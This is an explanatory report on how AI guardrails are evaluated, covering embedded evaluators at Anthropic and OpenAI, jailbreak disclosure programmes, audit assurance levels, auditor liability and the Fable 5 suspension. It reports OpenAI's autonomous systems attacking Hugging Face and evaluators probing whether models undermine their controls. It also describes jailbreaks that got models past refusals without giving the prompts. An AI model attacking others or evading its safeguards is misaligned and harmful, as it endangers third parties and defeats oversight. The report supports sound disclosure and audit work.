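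In the summer of 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident pushed both Anthropic and OpenAI to promise outside evaluators more access. Anthropic said it would embed them, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy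 Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic says that independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR published its first reports under the deeper access on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The reports were about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which has little to do with guardrails. METR has separately red-teamed the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, which are guardrails against misconduct by the AI rather than by a customer. So far, a customer cannot learn from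 METR's embedded reports how well Claude resists jailbreaks.

The new terms are better than the old ones, under which Anthropic could block publication altogether. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under those old terms. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the three had seen only the company's internal risk report, so there was less to redact. Anthropic could not block publication by the team with deep access, but it redacted most of the evidence that team had found most informative. More access may therefore give the public a better-informed opinion from reviewers but less of the evidence behind it.

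According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR secured the right to disclose the redactions and say whether a finding depended on the missing material. That right makes the arrangement tolerable. METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. It accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

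On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists alignment, safeguards and monitoring as the subjects of the assessments. According to the passages quoted by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the first assessments concern models "during training and internal use". The safeguards assessed are therefore mainly those meant to catch a model acting against OpenAI's wishes.

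Apollo's part comes closest to testing such a guardrail. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. The team will examine whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), where it chooses its own priorities, and has provisionally agreed to stress-test a monitoring system.

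Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, will examine OpenAI's internal tests for deception and manipulation, so it is checking the company's tests more than its guardrails. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside a model as it works, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and those researchers are the main readers of its work. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of its independence.

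None of these scopes centres on whether a stranger can prompt the released product into doing harm, which is what a bank or a school would ask.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of the terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls its own report, except that OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and Transluce cannot publish results about the internal-only models.

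The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gives the committee evidence that the public lacks. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. Transluce does not say that anyone must fix what it finds.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo could not establish it independently, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how the refusal limited its conclusions.

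OpenAI's arrangements also include a responsible disclosure period, in which it can request a delay in publication. In principles published in September, OpenAI had already asked assessors for time to fix problems before they published their findings, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense when a report describes an exploitable vulnerability, but much less sense when it describes a badly designed internal test.

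Critics said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise, and they are right about its wording, since Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can talk freely only with staff OpenAI approved in advance. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not agreed on the terms.

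### An outsider with a bypass

Most people who find a way past a guardrail are outsiders. A doctoral student, for example, might discover a universal jailbreak that gets models from five companies to give guidance on chemical weapons. The student would want the companies to fix it and would like some credit, but would first have trouble finding somewhere to report it.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either have no programme for reporting vulnerabilities or exclude jailbreaks from it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The programmes that exist cover conventional security flaws, such as a way into another user's account. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address and received only an automated reply. The report contained screenshots of several extremely harmful answers,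 including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon.

This is one person's account of one report, and the company may have acted on it without saying so. Barton-Cooper had no way to find out. That is itself a failing, because a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether it is safe to publish and has little reason to report again.

Developers may also have stayed silent for legal reasons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks because the record could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. It is unknown whether that happened here, but a developer that answers a report creates proof that it knew about the problem, which its lawyers might well want to avoid.

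Google does not think a disclosure programme is the right way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on reporting tools inside its products. This position has some merit, because a conventional bug usually has a definite fix, while a developer may have to retrain a classifier to stop a jailbreak and then check that it hasn't started blocking legitimate questions from chemistry students. Reporting tools inside the product also suit ordinary users who want to flag a bad answer.

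Google's two reporting tools suit the doctoral student badly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both. A "thumbs-down" lets the user label an answer as unsafe, but Google sends no acknowledgement and offers no way to track the report. The other tool is a form that asks why the content is unlawful in the user's country and warns that Google may take no action. Neither has a place to explain the method, which is what Google would need to know. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that repairs must be slow, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right that repairs are slow, that is a reason for it to hear about problems early.

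### Signing, and waiting for a grade

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Applicants must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement before submitting anything. Anthropic's terms bar participants from revealing jailbreaks outside the programme without its express consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

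These terms cause a problem when a jailbreak works on five companies' models. A student who reports it to Anthropic may not be free to warn Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous, and a student without a lawyer will probably assume that warning the other companies is forbidden, which leaves their models exposed.

The developer then decides how serious the jailbreak is, using criteria that the student has not seen. It has a reason to rate the jailbreak as less serious, because companies like to say their models withstood outside attacks. Hacker News users made a related complaint about OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, saying that participants cannot appeal if the company rejects their report and must still stay silent. One potential participant wrote that the work was well within their interests but that signing the agreement was "a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris,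 who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

The student also takes a risk by refusing to sign. Looking for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage policies, so a company could close the student's account or threaten to sue. Companies often promise not to pursue people who report security flaws in good faith, but that promise may not cover jailbreaks if the security programme excludes them. It is hard to measure how much research this fear prevents, because people who decide not to look leave no record.

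Some researchers publish on social media instead, where criminals can copy the method before anyone repairs the guardrail. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher has an incentive to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

After the trouble over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks against that model on less restrictive terms. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks remains closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic needed to show the US government a credible process for cyber reports. That is plausible, though a company also has better grounds for caution about chemical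 and biological jailbreaks, because a hospital can patch its software after a cyber technique leaks, while there is no comparable way to protect the public from a nerve agent.

The Future of Life Institute looked at disclosure and bug bounties in its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades companies. For risk assessment, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received C+, Meta D+ and SpaceXAI D−. This category covers much more than how companies treat outsiders, so Google received the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic even though they accept jailbreak reports and Google does not. The grades are therefore of little use for finding out where to report a bypass.

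### How much secrecy a bypass needs

Keeping quiet about a new jailbreak is often right, because publishing it spares attackers the work of finding it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram has trained members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbroken models. Publishing the student's method on the day it was discovered would help such people and would protect no one until the developers responded.

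Secrecy can still be useful after a developer patches a jailbreak, because the same attack may work on a competitor's model or, with small changes, on the patched one. It will also keep working on unpatched copies that people have already downloaded. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also lets the organisation withhold some of its attack prompts so that it can later check whether a developer fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the published examples.

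Confidentiality also gives evaluators more access. Anthropic argues that some information about its safety work would help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, so it shows that information to evaluators rather than the public and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. Without a right to redact, the company would probably show evaluators less, and nobody outside would know what the withheld information contained.

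These arguments justify hiding the method, sometimes for a long time, but not hiding that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the developer took to fix it. The bounty agreements make all of this confidential. A customer could use this information to choose a safer product, while an attacker would gain almost nothing from it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave sensibly propose that an agreement should keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let the researcher describe the work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. It should also let the researcher tell governments and other affected developers.

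Transluce's disclosure policy shows how a fixed period could work. For serious security flaws, including universal jailbreaks, Transluce tells the developer first and generally publishes within 60 days, unless both agree to wait and the developer is making an honest effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw. It handles most other bad behaviour, such as flattery or manipulation, case by case, because there may be no specific fix to wait for and publicity may help people choose a better product. Transluce acknowledges that agreements for privileged access can override this policy, and its own pilot at OpenAI may involve such an agreement.

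### A safe harbour and a clearing house

A researcher safe harbour would protect people who test guardrails in good faith from being punished for it. A company would promise not to sue them or close their accounts, or a law would give them the same protection. Keeping the account matters as much as not being sued to a researcher who needs it to do the work. A company's promise cannot bind a prosecutor or the other four companies whose models the student tested.

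Developers can fairly object that a criminal caught extracting weapons advice could also claim to be a researcher. A workable safe harbour would therefore need conditions, such as reporting promptly, collecting no more harmful material than the report requires and not passing it on. Registering in advance would make honest testers easier to recognise, but it would exclude someone who comes across a bypass by accident. Developers have one practical reason to offer a safe harbour, which is that Transluce may withhold advance notice from a company that has none or has a record of retaliating against researchers. Such a company could learn about a flaw at the same time as everyone else, and its users would bear some of the risk.

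Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house for reports, because a safe harbour would not tell the student where to send the report or make five companies read it. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. CERT/CC takes in a report, contacts every affected company, helps coordinate the repairs and publishes an advisory when they are ready. A company can ask for more time, but it cannot keep the finding secret indefinitely.

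A clearing house for jailbreaks would first check the student's identity and have them sign a limited confidentiality agreement. Specialists would grade the jailbreak against criteria that all the leading developers had helped to write. The clearing house would then notify the five companies and the relevant governments at the same time, and set a period for repairs. After that, the student could publish a suitable account, and would receive credit and a bounty from a fund that the developers pay into. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them.

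Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and might benefit from such a system, but the proposal would do far more for people with much less standing. Its supporters need to address some difficulties. A store of unrepaired universal jailbreaks would attract thieves. Developers who fund the bounties could try to influence the grades. It may also be hard to tell when a jailbreak is fixed, because a classifier that stops the reported version may miss a reworded one.

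According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, academics at six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released a first version of the intake, FLARE-AI, in July 2026. This open-source tool sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, so the student could submit one report without first finding a contact at each company. But the tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond. With ordinary software, the prospect of publication pushes slow companies to fix flaws. That pressure is weaker here, because a responsible coordinator could publish the fact that a developer had not fixed its model, but not a working method for getting chemical-weapons advice from it.

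## What makes an audit trustworthy, and who answers when it is wrong?

Customers usually can't see the logs, bug reports and test results that would show how well a guardrail works, and developers have good reasons to keep some of them secret. An auditor could read the confidential material and publish a conclusion, but customers would have to trust the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for earning that trust.

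They define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party assessment that verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have "deep, secure access to non-public information". "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. FAR.AI's leaderboard is not an audit in this sense, because FAR.AI had only the access that any customer has.

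Part of such an audit is a compliance review, which checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, its policy on which dangers call for which guardrails. The auditor might read the release records to confirm that nobody skipped a required test. This is useful, but a developer that promises less can pass more easily. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing regulations contain few substantive standards and generally just require companies to have a policy, so auditors often have little else to measure a developer against.

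Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) alongside the paper in January 2026. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) describes AVERI as a think tank that promotes audits and works on standards for them but doesn't carry them out. This removes one conflict of interest, but others remain. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist AI insurer, and the paper's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all have more work if audits became normal.

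### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. The level describes the audit, not the product, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a guardrail is very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit can establish | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Prompting several versions, with classifiers on and off; some internal information | Glaring problems, taking the company largely at its word | $300,000–$600,000 |
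| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews, some access to model internals | Negligence and cherry-picked results, assuming no active deception | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, relevant decisions and staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception by a well-resourced company | Several million dollars a year |

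They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might mean companies that had a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. They considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to become practical in the first half of 2026. The higher levels still need research, and the cost estimates are very uncertain.

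They count METR's earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 look more like AAL-2 in length and use of interviews, but that work examined the speed of AI research rather than the strength of a guardrail.

### The evidence an auditor would need

Suppose a developer says that its classifier blocks nearly all requests for help with writing attack software. At AAL-1, the auditor would attack the product with the classifier on and then send the same requests with it off, to learn whether the classifier or the model's own training had stopped them. The auditor would mostly have to trust the developer's statement of the threshold, the score at which the classifier blocks a request. The auditor could honestly report that it found no reliable bypass in three weeks, but not that every customer gets the same protection.

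At AAL-2 the auditor would inspect the threshold, past incidents and the history of changes. If engineers loosened the threshold after customers complained about refusals, the history should show who approved the change and whether anyone repeated the tests. The auditor would also check that the version being tested matches the one customers use.

Logs of blocked requests are easy to examine because the classifier has already labelled them, but harmful requests that it missed are much harder to find. If one in every 100,000 conversations that the classifier allowed was harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing none. The auditor would do better to look where misses are likely, such as conversations that scored just below the threshold, accounts that the developer later banned and jailbreaks that outsiders reported. This means reading some customers' private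 conversations, so the developer would have to remove identifying details or restrict who can read the conversations.

An AAL-3 auditor would continuously monitor the settings of every model, including internal versions and those built for particular customers, and would see each exception when managers granted it. An AAL-4 auditor would no longer rely on ordinary logs and would verify, down to the hardware, that the guardrail on record was the one running. That would be excessive for most guardrails, and Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

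They argue for examining the whole company because an auditor can be right about one part and wrong about the overall risk, a mistake they call an abstraction error. Auditors can easily make this mistake with guardrails. A strong classifier on the main chatbot gives no protection if the same model runs without it for another customer, or if a thief copies the weights.

Even a company-wide audit would miss some guardrails, because the proposal covers only developers, and mainly models whose weights they keep private. It doesn't cover a classifier from an independent guardrail supplier or a filter that a bank adds to a model it bought. Brundage and colleagues say an audit of a company like the bank would be fully credible only if somebody had also audited the underlying model.

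### When a clean result expires

A clean audit result applies only to the particular model, guardrail and set of attacks tested. It can become outdated when developers retrain the model, which can change what it refuses, or when they replace a classifier, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. Even if the developers change nothing, it can become outdated when someone publishes a universal jailbreak.

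Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when one no longer holds. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, look at releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. The paper's examples of conditions are the model version, the safety configuration and how the company deploys the system, all of which the developer controls. A guardrail's certificate should also depend on whether anyone has since found an attack that defeats the guardrail.

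Automatic expiry could discourage developers from fixing jailbreaks. They often fix one by changing the classifier, and if every change cancelled the certificate, a developer would lose it with each such fix. The auditor and developer could instead agree in advance which changes are minor, and rerun a stored set of attacks and harmless requests after each one. The auditor would have to keep part of that set secret and refresh it, so that the developer couldn't prepare for it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed how big a change should trigger a new review.

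### Keeping the auditor independent

An auditor who wants another contract has a reason to go easy on the client, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their money from a few large clients.

Accounting bodies often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If an AI auditor's clients all paid the same, it would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to buy audits. The firm could take on other work, or the limit could be raised, but a higher limit would protect independence less. It would be better for someone other than the developer to pay, as Brundage and colleagues require from AAL-3 upwards. This could be an insurer, though insurers have their own financial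 interest in the findings, or a common fund, which would need someone impartial to run it. METR and Transluce take no fee for their embedded work, but they still need the developer to give them access.

Developers can also steer an audit towards their strongest product. The proposed remedy is a standard contract that lets auditors choose their methods, widen the inquiry when they find something worrying, and report what they had to leave out. Under such a contract, the developer can't know in advance how much the audit will cost or how much of its engineers' time it will take.

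If a developer withholds evidence without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. This works only when the auditor knows that something is missing. Choosing log entries at random makes selective disclosure harder, and protecting or rewarding whistleblowers could expose other omissions. But wide access creates a security risk, because the classifier and its thresholds would help an attacker. To limit this risk, auditors can work on company premises and devices, which is slow, or run tests in a secure computing environment that hides each side's secrets from the other. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried such an environment, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

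Few people can both break a modern guardrail and judge how a company makes decisions, and the developers can offer them higher salaries. Brundage told Kahn that audits could use "dream teams" drawn from accounting firms, security testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities. In a mixed team, each specialist may assume that another has checked the weak point, so the paper proposes that one lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit. Many experts also own shares in AI companies. The lead auditor could not hold a direct stake in the client, but other members could keep their shares if they disclosed them. This keeps enough experts available, though some team members would still have a financial interest in the client.

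Publishing the full report would help attackers, so it would go only to the company's board and sometimes a regulator. The public would get a summary of the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions, which the auditor had confirmed was fair. This summary would help attackers very little, but customers couldn't use it to check the auditor's reasoning.

Somebody with access to the full report should therefore check the auditor's work. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that the United States created to oversee company auditors after the Enron scandal. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and fine them or withdraw their accreditation for serious failures. Passing the necessary laws would take time, and the body would need members from outside the AI and auditing industries so that it didn't serve the interests of either.

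### What American courts have said about strangers

A regulator that punishes a bad auditor does not compensate the people harmed by the mistake. The auditor's client can usually sue under their contract, but it is much less clear when someone with no contract can sue.

The classic case restricting auditors' liability to outsiders is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), decided by New York's highest court. Touche, Niven had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., and supplied 32 copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. The balance sheet showed a healthy company, but Stern was insolvent. Ultramares relied on the certificate, lent Stern money and lost it. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that Ultramares could not recover for ordinary negligence, because accountants might then face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate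 class". The court did allow a new trial on fraud, since an auditor who certifies accounts without genuinely believing them may be committing fraud. Many states have since let a limited group of people sue for negligence if the auditor knew that they would rely on the work.

In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman in California bought shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a Hearst magazine, and was badly hurt when she slipped on her kitchen floor. Hearst had neither made nor sold the shoes, but the appeals court held that she could sue the company for negligent misrepresentation because it had encouraged shoppers to rely on its examination of products and profited from their trust. The court rejected strict liability because Hearst had endorsed at most the general design and materials, not every pair. It ruled before any trial, so it did not decide whether Hearst had been careless.

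### The breast-implant certifier

European courts have dealt with a much larger failure. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. Its certifier was the German company TÜV Rheinland, acting as a "notified body". Notified bodies are private organisations that check manufacturers under EU law before a medical device can carry the CE mark. The authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010 and PIP became insolvent, so injured women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

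The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) concerned Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received the implants in Germany and later had them removed. The court held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or check business records. The body must still act when it has evidence that a device may not comply, according to Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Defective medical devices* that the judges saw the purpose of the notified body's role as protecting end users, but left national courts to decide whether users could sue it directly.

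French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV was liable. A court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed the decision. In 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned the reversal and sent the case to Paris, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence upheld two other judgments against TÜV. The court accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 that lacked proof of the certified model, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) put the award at €3,000 each, which comes to about €40 million.

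The Cour de cassation (2023) then set out what the auditors should have noticed. Purchase records available to them showed that PIP had bought too little approved gel to make its implants, and none in 2004. The auditors had also found large, repeated departures from the approved quality system in sterilisation and complaint handling. These signs justified a surprise visit, but auditors from TÜV Rheinland France, a company in the same group, played down the defects, recommended keeping the certificate and grew steadily closer to PIP. The court accepted that women and distributors outside the EU could claim compensation, and treated the women's anxiety as a loss in its own right.

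TÜV's defence had some basis. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that PIP systematically hid the fraud and that the criminal courts found TÜV to be a victim of it. It also stresses that the Cour de cassation quashed all or part of the appeal judgments and sent the case to Lyon, whereas Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported that the same rulings had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability. The quashing went partly against TÜV, because the Paris court had held that the company had no duty to make surprise visits before September 2006, and the Cour de cassation found this inconsistent with the suspicious gel records from earlier years. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that in two 2024 rulings the Cour de cassation again held that the certifier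 could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect.

### If the guardrail fails after the audit

Suppose an auditor passes a chatbot's cybersecurity guardrail. Six months later, a criminal jailbreaks the chatbot and uses its help to shut down a hospital's computers. The jailbreak alone does not show that the audit was bad, because even a strong guardrail can fail. The hospital would have to show that the auditor did careless work or claimed more than the evidence supported.

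In the United States, the hospital would first have to overcome the fact that it never read the audit and so did not rely on it. A bank that bought the chatbot because of the certificate resembles the lender in *Ultramares* or the shopper in *Hanberry*, and its position is better if the auditor knew it would receive the report. Under another rule, in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, someone who carelessly performs a safety service for one party can be liable for physical harm to another, sometimes even if the victim did not rely on the service. An injured patient might be able to use this rule, but a hospital that had only lost money probably could not.

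The French rulings are more favorable to such third parties because they link the certifier's failures to the continued sale of the product. But TÜV had a role under EU law that was meant to protect users, which an auditor with only a private contract lacks. The French approach would apply most easily to guardrail auditors if a statute gave them a similar role.

The duty to react to warning signs should transfer well to guardrail audits. The equivalent of PIP's missing gel would be a log showing that the classifier had checked far fewer messages than the chatbot had answered. An auditor who had that log and passed the guardrail anyway could hardly blame the developer for hiding the problem. Deeper access therefore makes an audit more valuable but also increases the auditor's liability, which could tempt a cautious firm to ask for less. The wording of the certificate also matters, because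 an auditor who certifies that specialists failed to break a named version in 300 hours promises much less than one who certifies the guardrail as "secure".

Damages could easily ruin a small auditor. In February 2023 a French court awarded 13 of PIP's victims an average of €16,555 each, a decision their lawyers called a benchmark, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Awarding the same average to all 13,456 women in the Aix case would cost about €223 million, hundreds of times the fee for an AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will refuse to examine the riskiest systems, or that developers will sue auditors over unfavourable findings. They suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warn against leaving victims unable to claim from either the developer or the auditor.

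In *Liability Rules and Standards* (March 2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked whether auditors should be liable for faulty work only to the clients who hire them or also to the public, as "public fiduciaries". NTIA left the answer to courts, agencies and legislatures. The Future Society, a nonprofit that commented on the question, argued that absolute liability would wrongly assume that auditors can find novel risks. It preferred to share liability among developers, deployers and auditors, and warned of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an audit to escape its own responsibility.

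A limited duty to the public would answer much of that objection. Auditors would be liable for ignoring warning signs or overstating their findings, but not for every new jailbreak. Courts would still have to decide how much checking was reasonable, which is difficult while the profession has few agreed standards.

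## Who decides whether a reported bypass is serious?

When someone reports a way around a guardrail after release, the developer and the government have to judge quickly how dangerous it is. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government read the same report about Claude Fable 5 and reached opposite conclusions. They had no agreed scale of severity and no neutral assessor. The government decided the question by issuing an export-control order, and no one could use the model for nearly three weeks.

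### Three days on the market

Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's staff, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking its guardrails. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), citing the model's documentation, reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Both statements can be true if that jailbreak worked only on a narrow range of requests.

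The company also told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fable 5 went on general release on Tuesday 9 June.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and the supplier of much of its computing, then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws after it had refused a more direct request. Amazon took their report to the administration on Thursday evening. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. It is unclear why Amazon ran the tests. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback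 on the model, and Amazon would not discuss the conversations.

On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a Commerce Department order forbidding it to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

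### "Dario refused"

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's side on X the next day. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken the guardrails that separate the public model from Mythos's full cyber abilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote, and the government issued the order "reluctantly" (quoted in New Kerala, 2026). He also argued that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, so it could hardly call a bypass trivial if it let strangers use those abilities.

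There are good arguments for this position. Amazon had a financial stake in Anthropic's success, which makes its warning more credible. Officials could not establish in an afternoon that the flaw was narrow, and they could restore a model withdrawn by mistake, but nobody can undo a successful cyberattack. They also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass, though this suspicion is weakly supported. Semafor, which reported it, could not find out what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass.

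Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, that the flaws it exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It argued more broadly that the government's standard, under which one narrow bypass justified recalling a model, would halt nearly all new releases because every guardrail in the industry has narrow bypasses. Anthropic had aimed to make bypasses either narrow or very hard to find, but had never promised an unbreakable guardrail. It kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect successful bypasses.

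The company also objected to the procedure, saying that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the order did not explain the security concern. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter, supports the second complaint. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary.

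The two sides disagree most sharply about Friday's calls. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade the company and failed. A source at Anthropic says that in a 1 p.m. call the company was given 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. Both accounts could be true if Amodei spent the calls arguing that there was nothing serious to fix, which is roughly what Politico reported. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access "rather than dismissing as isolated". But Anthropic did not announce a repair until 18 days later, so on that Friday withdrawing the model was probably the only way to satisfy the government.

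### What Amazon's researchers found
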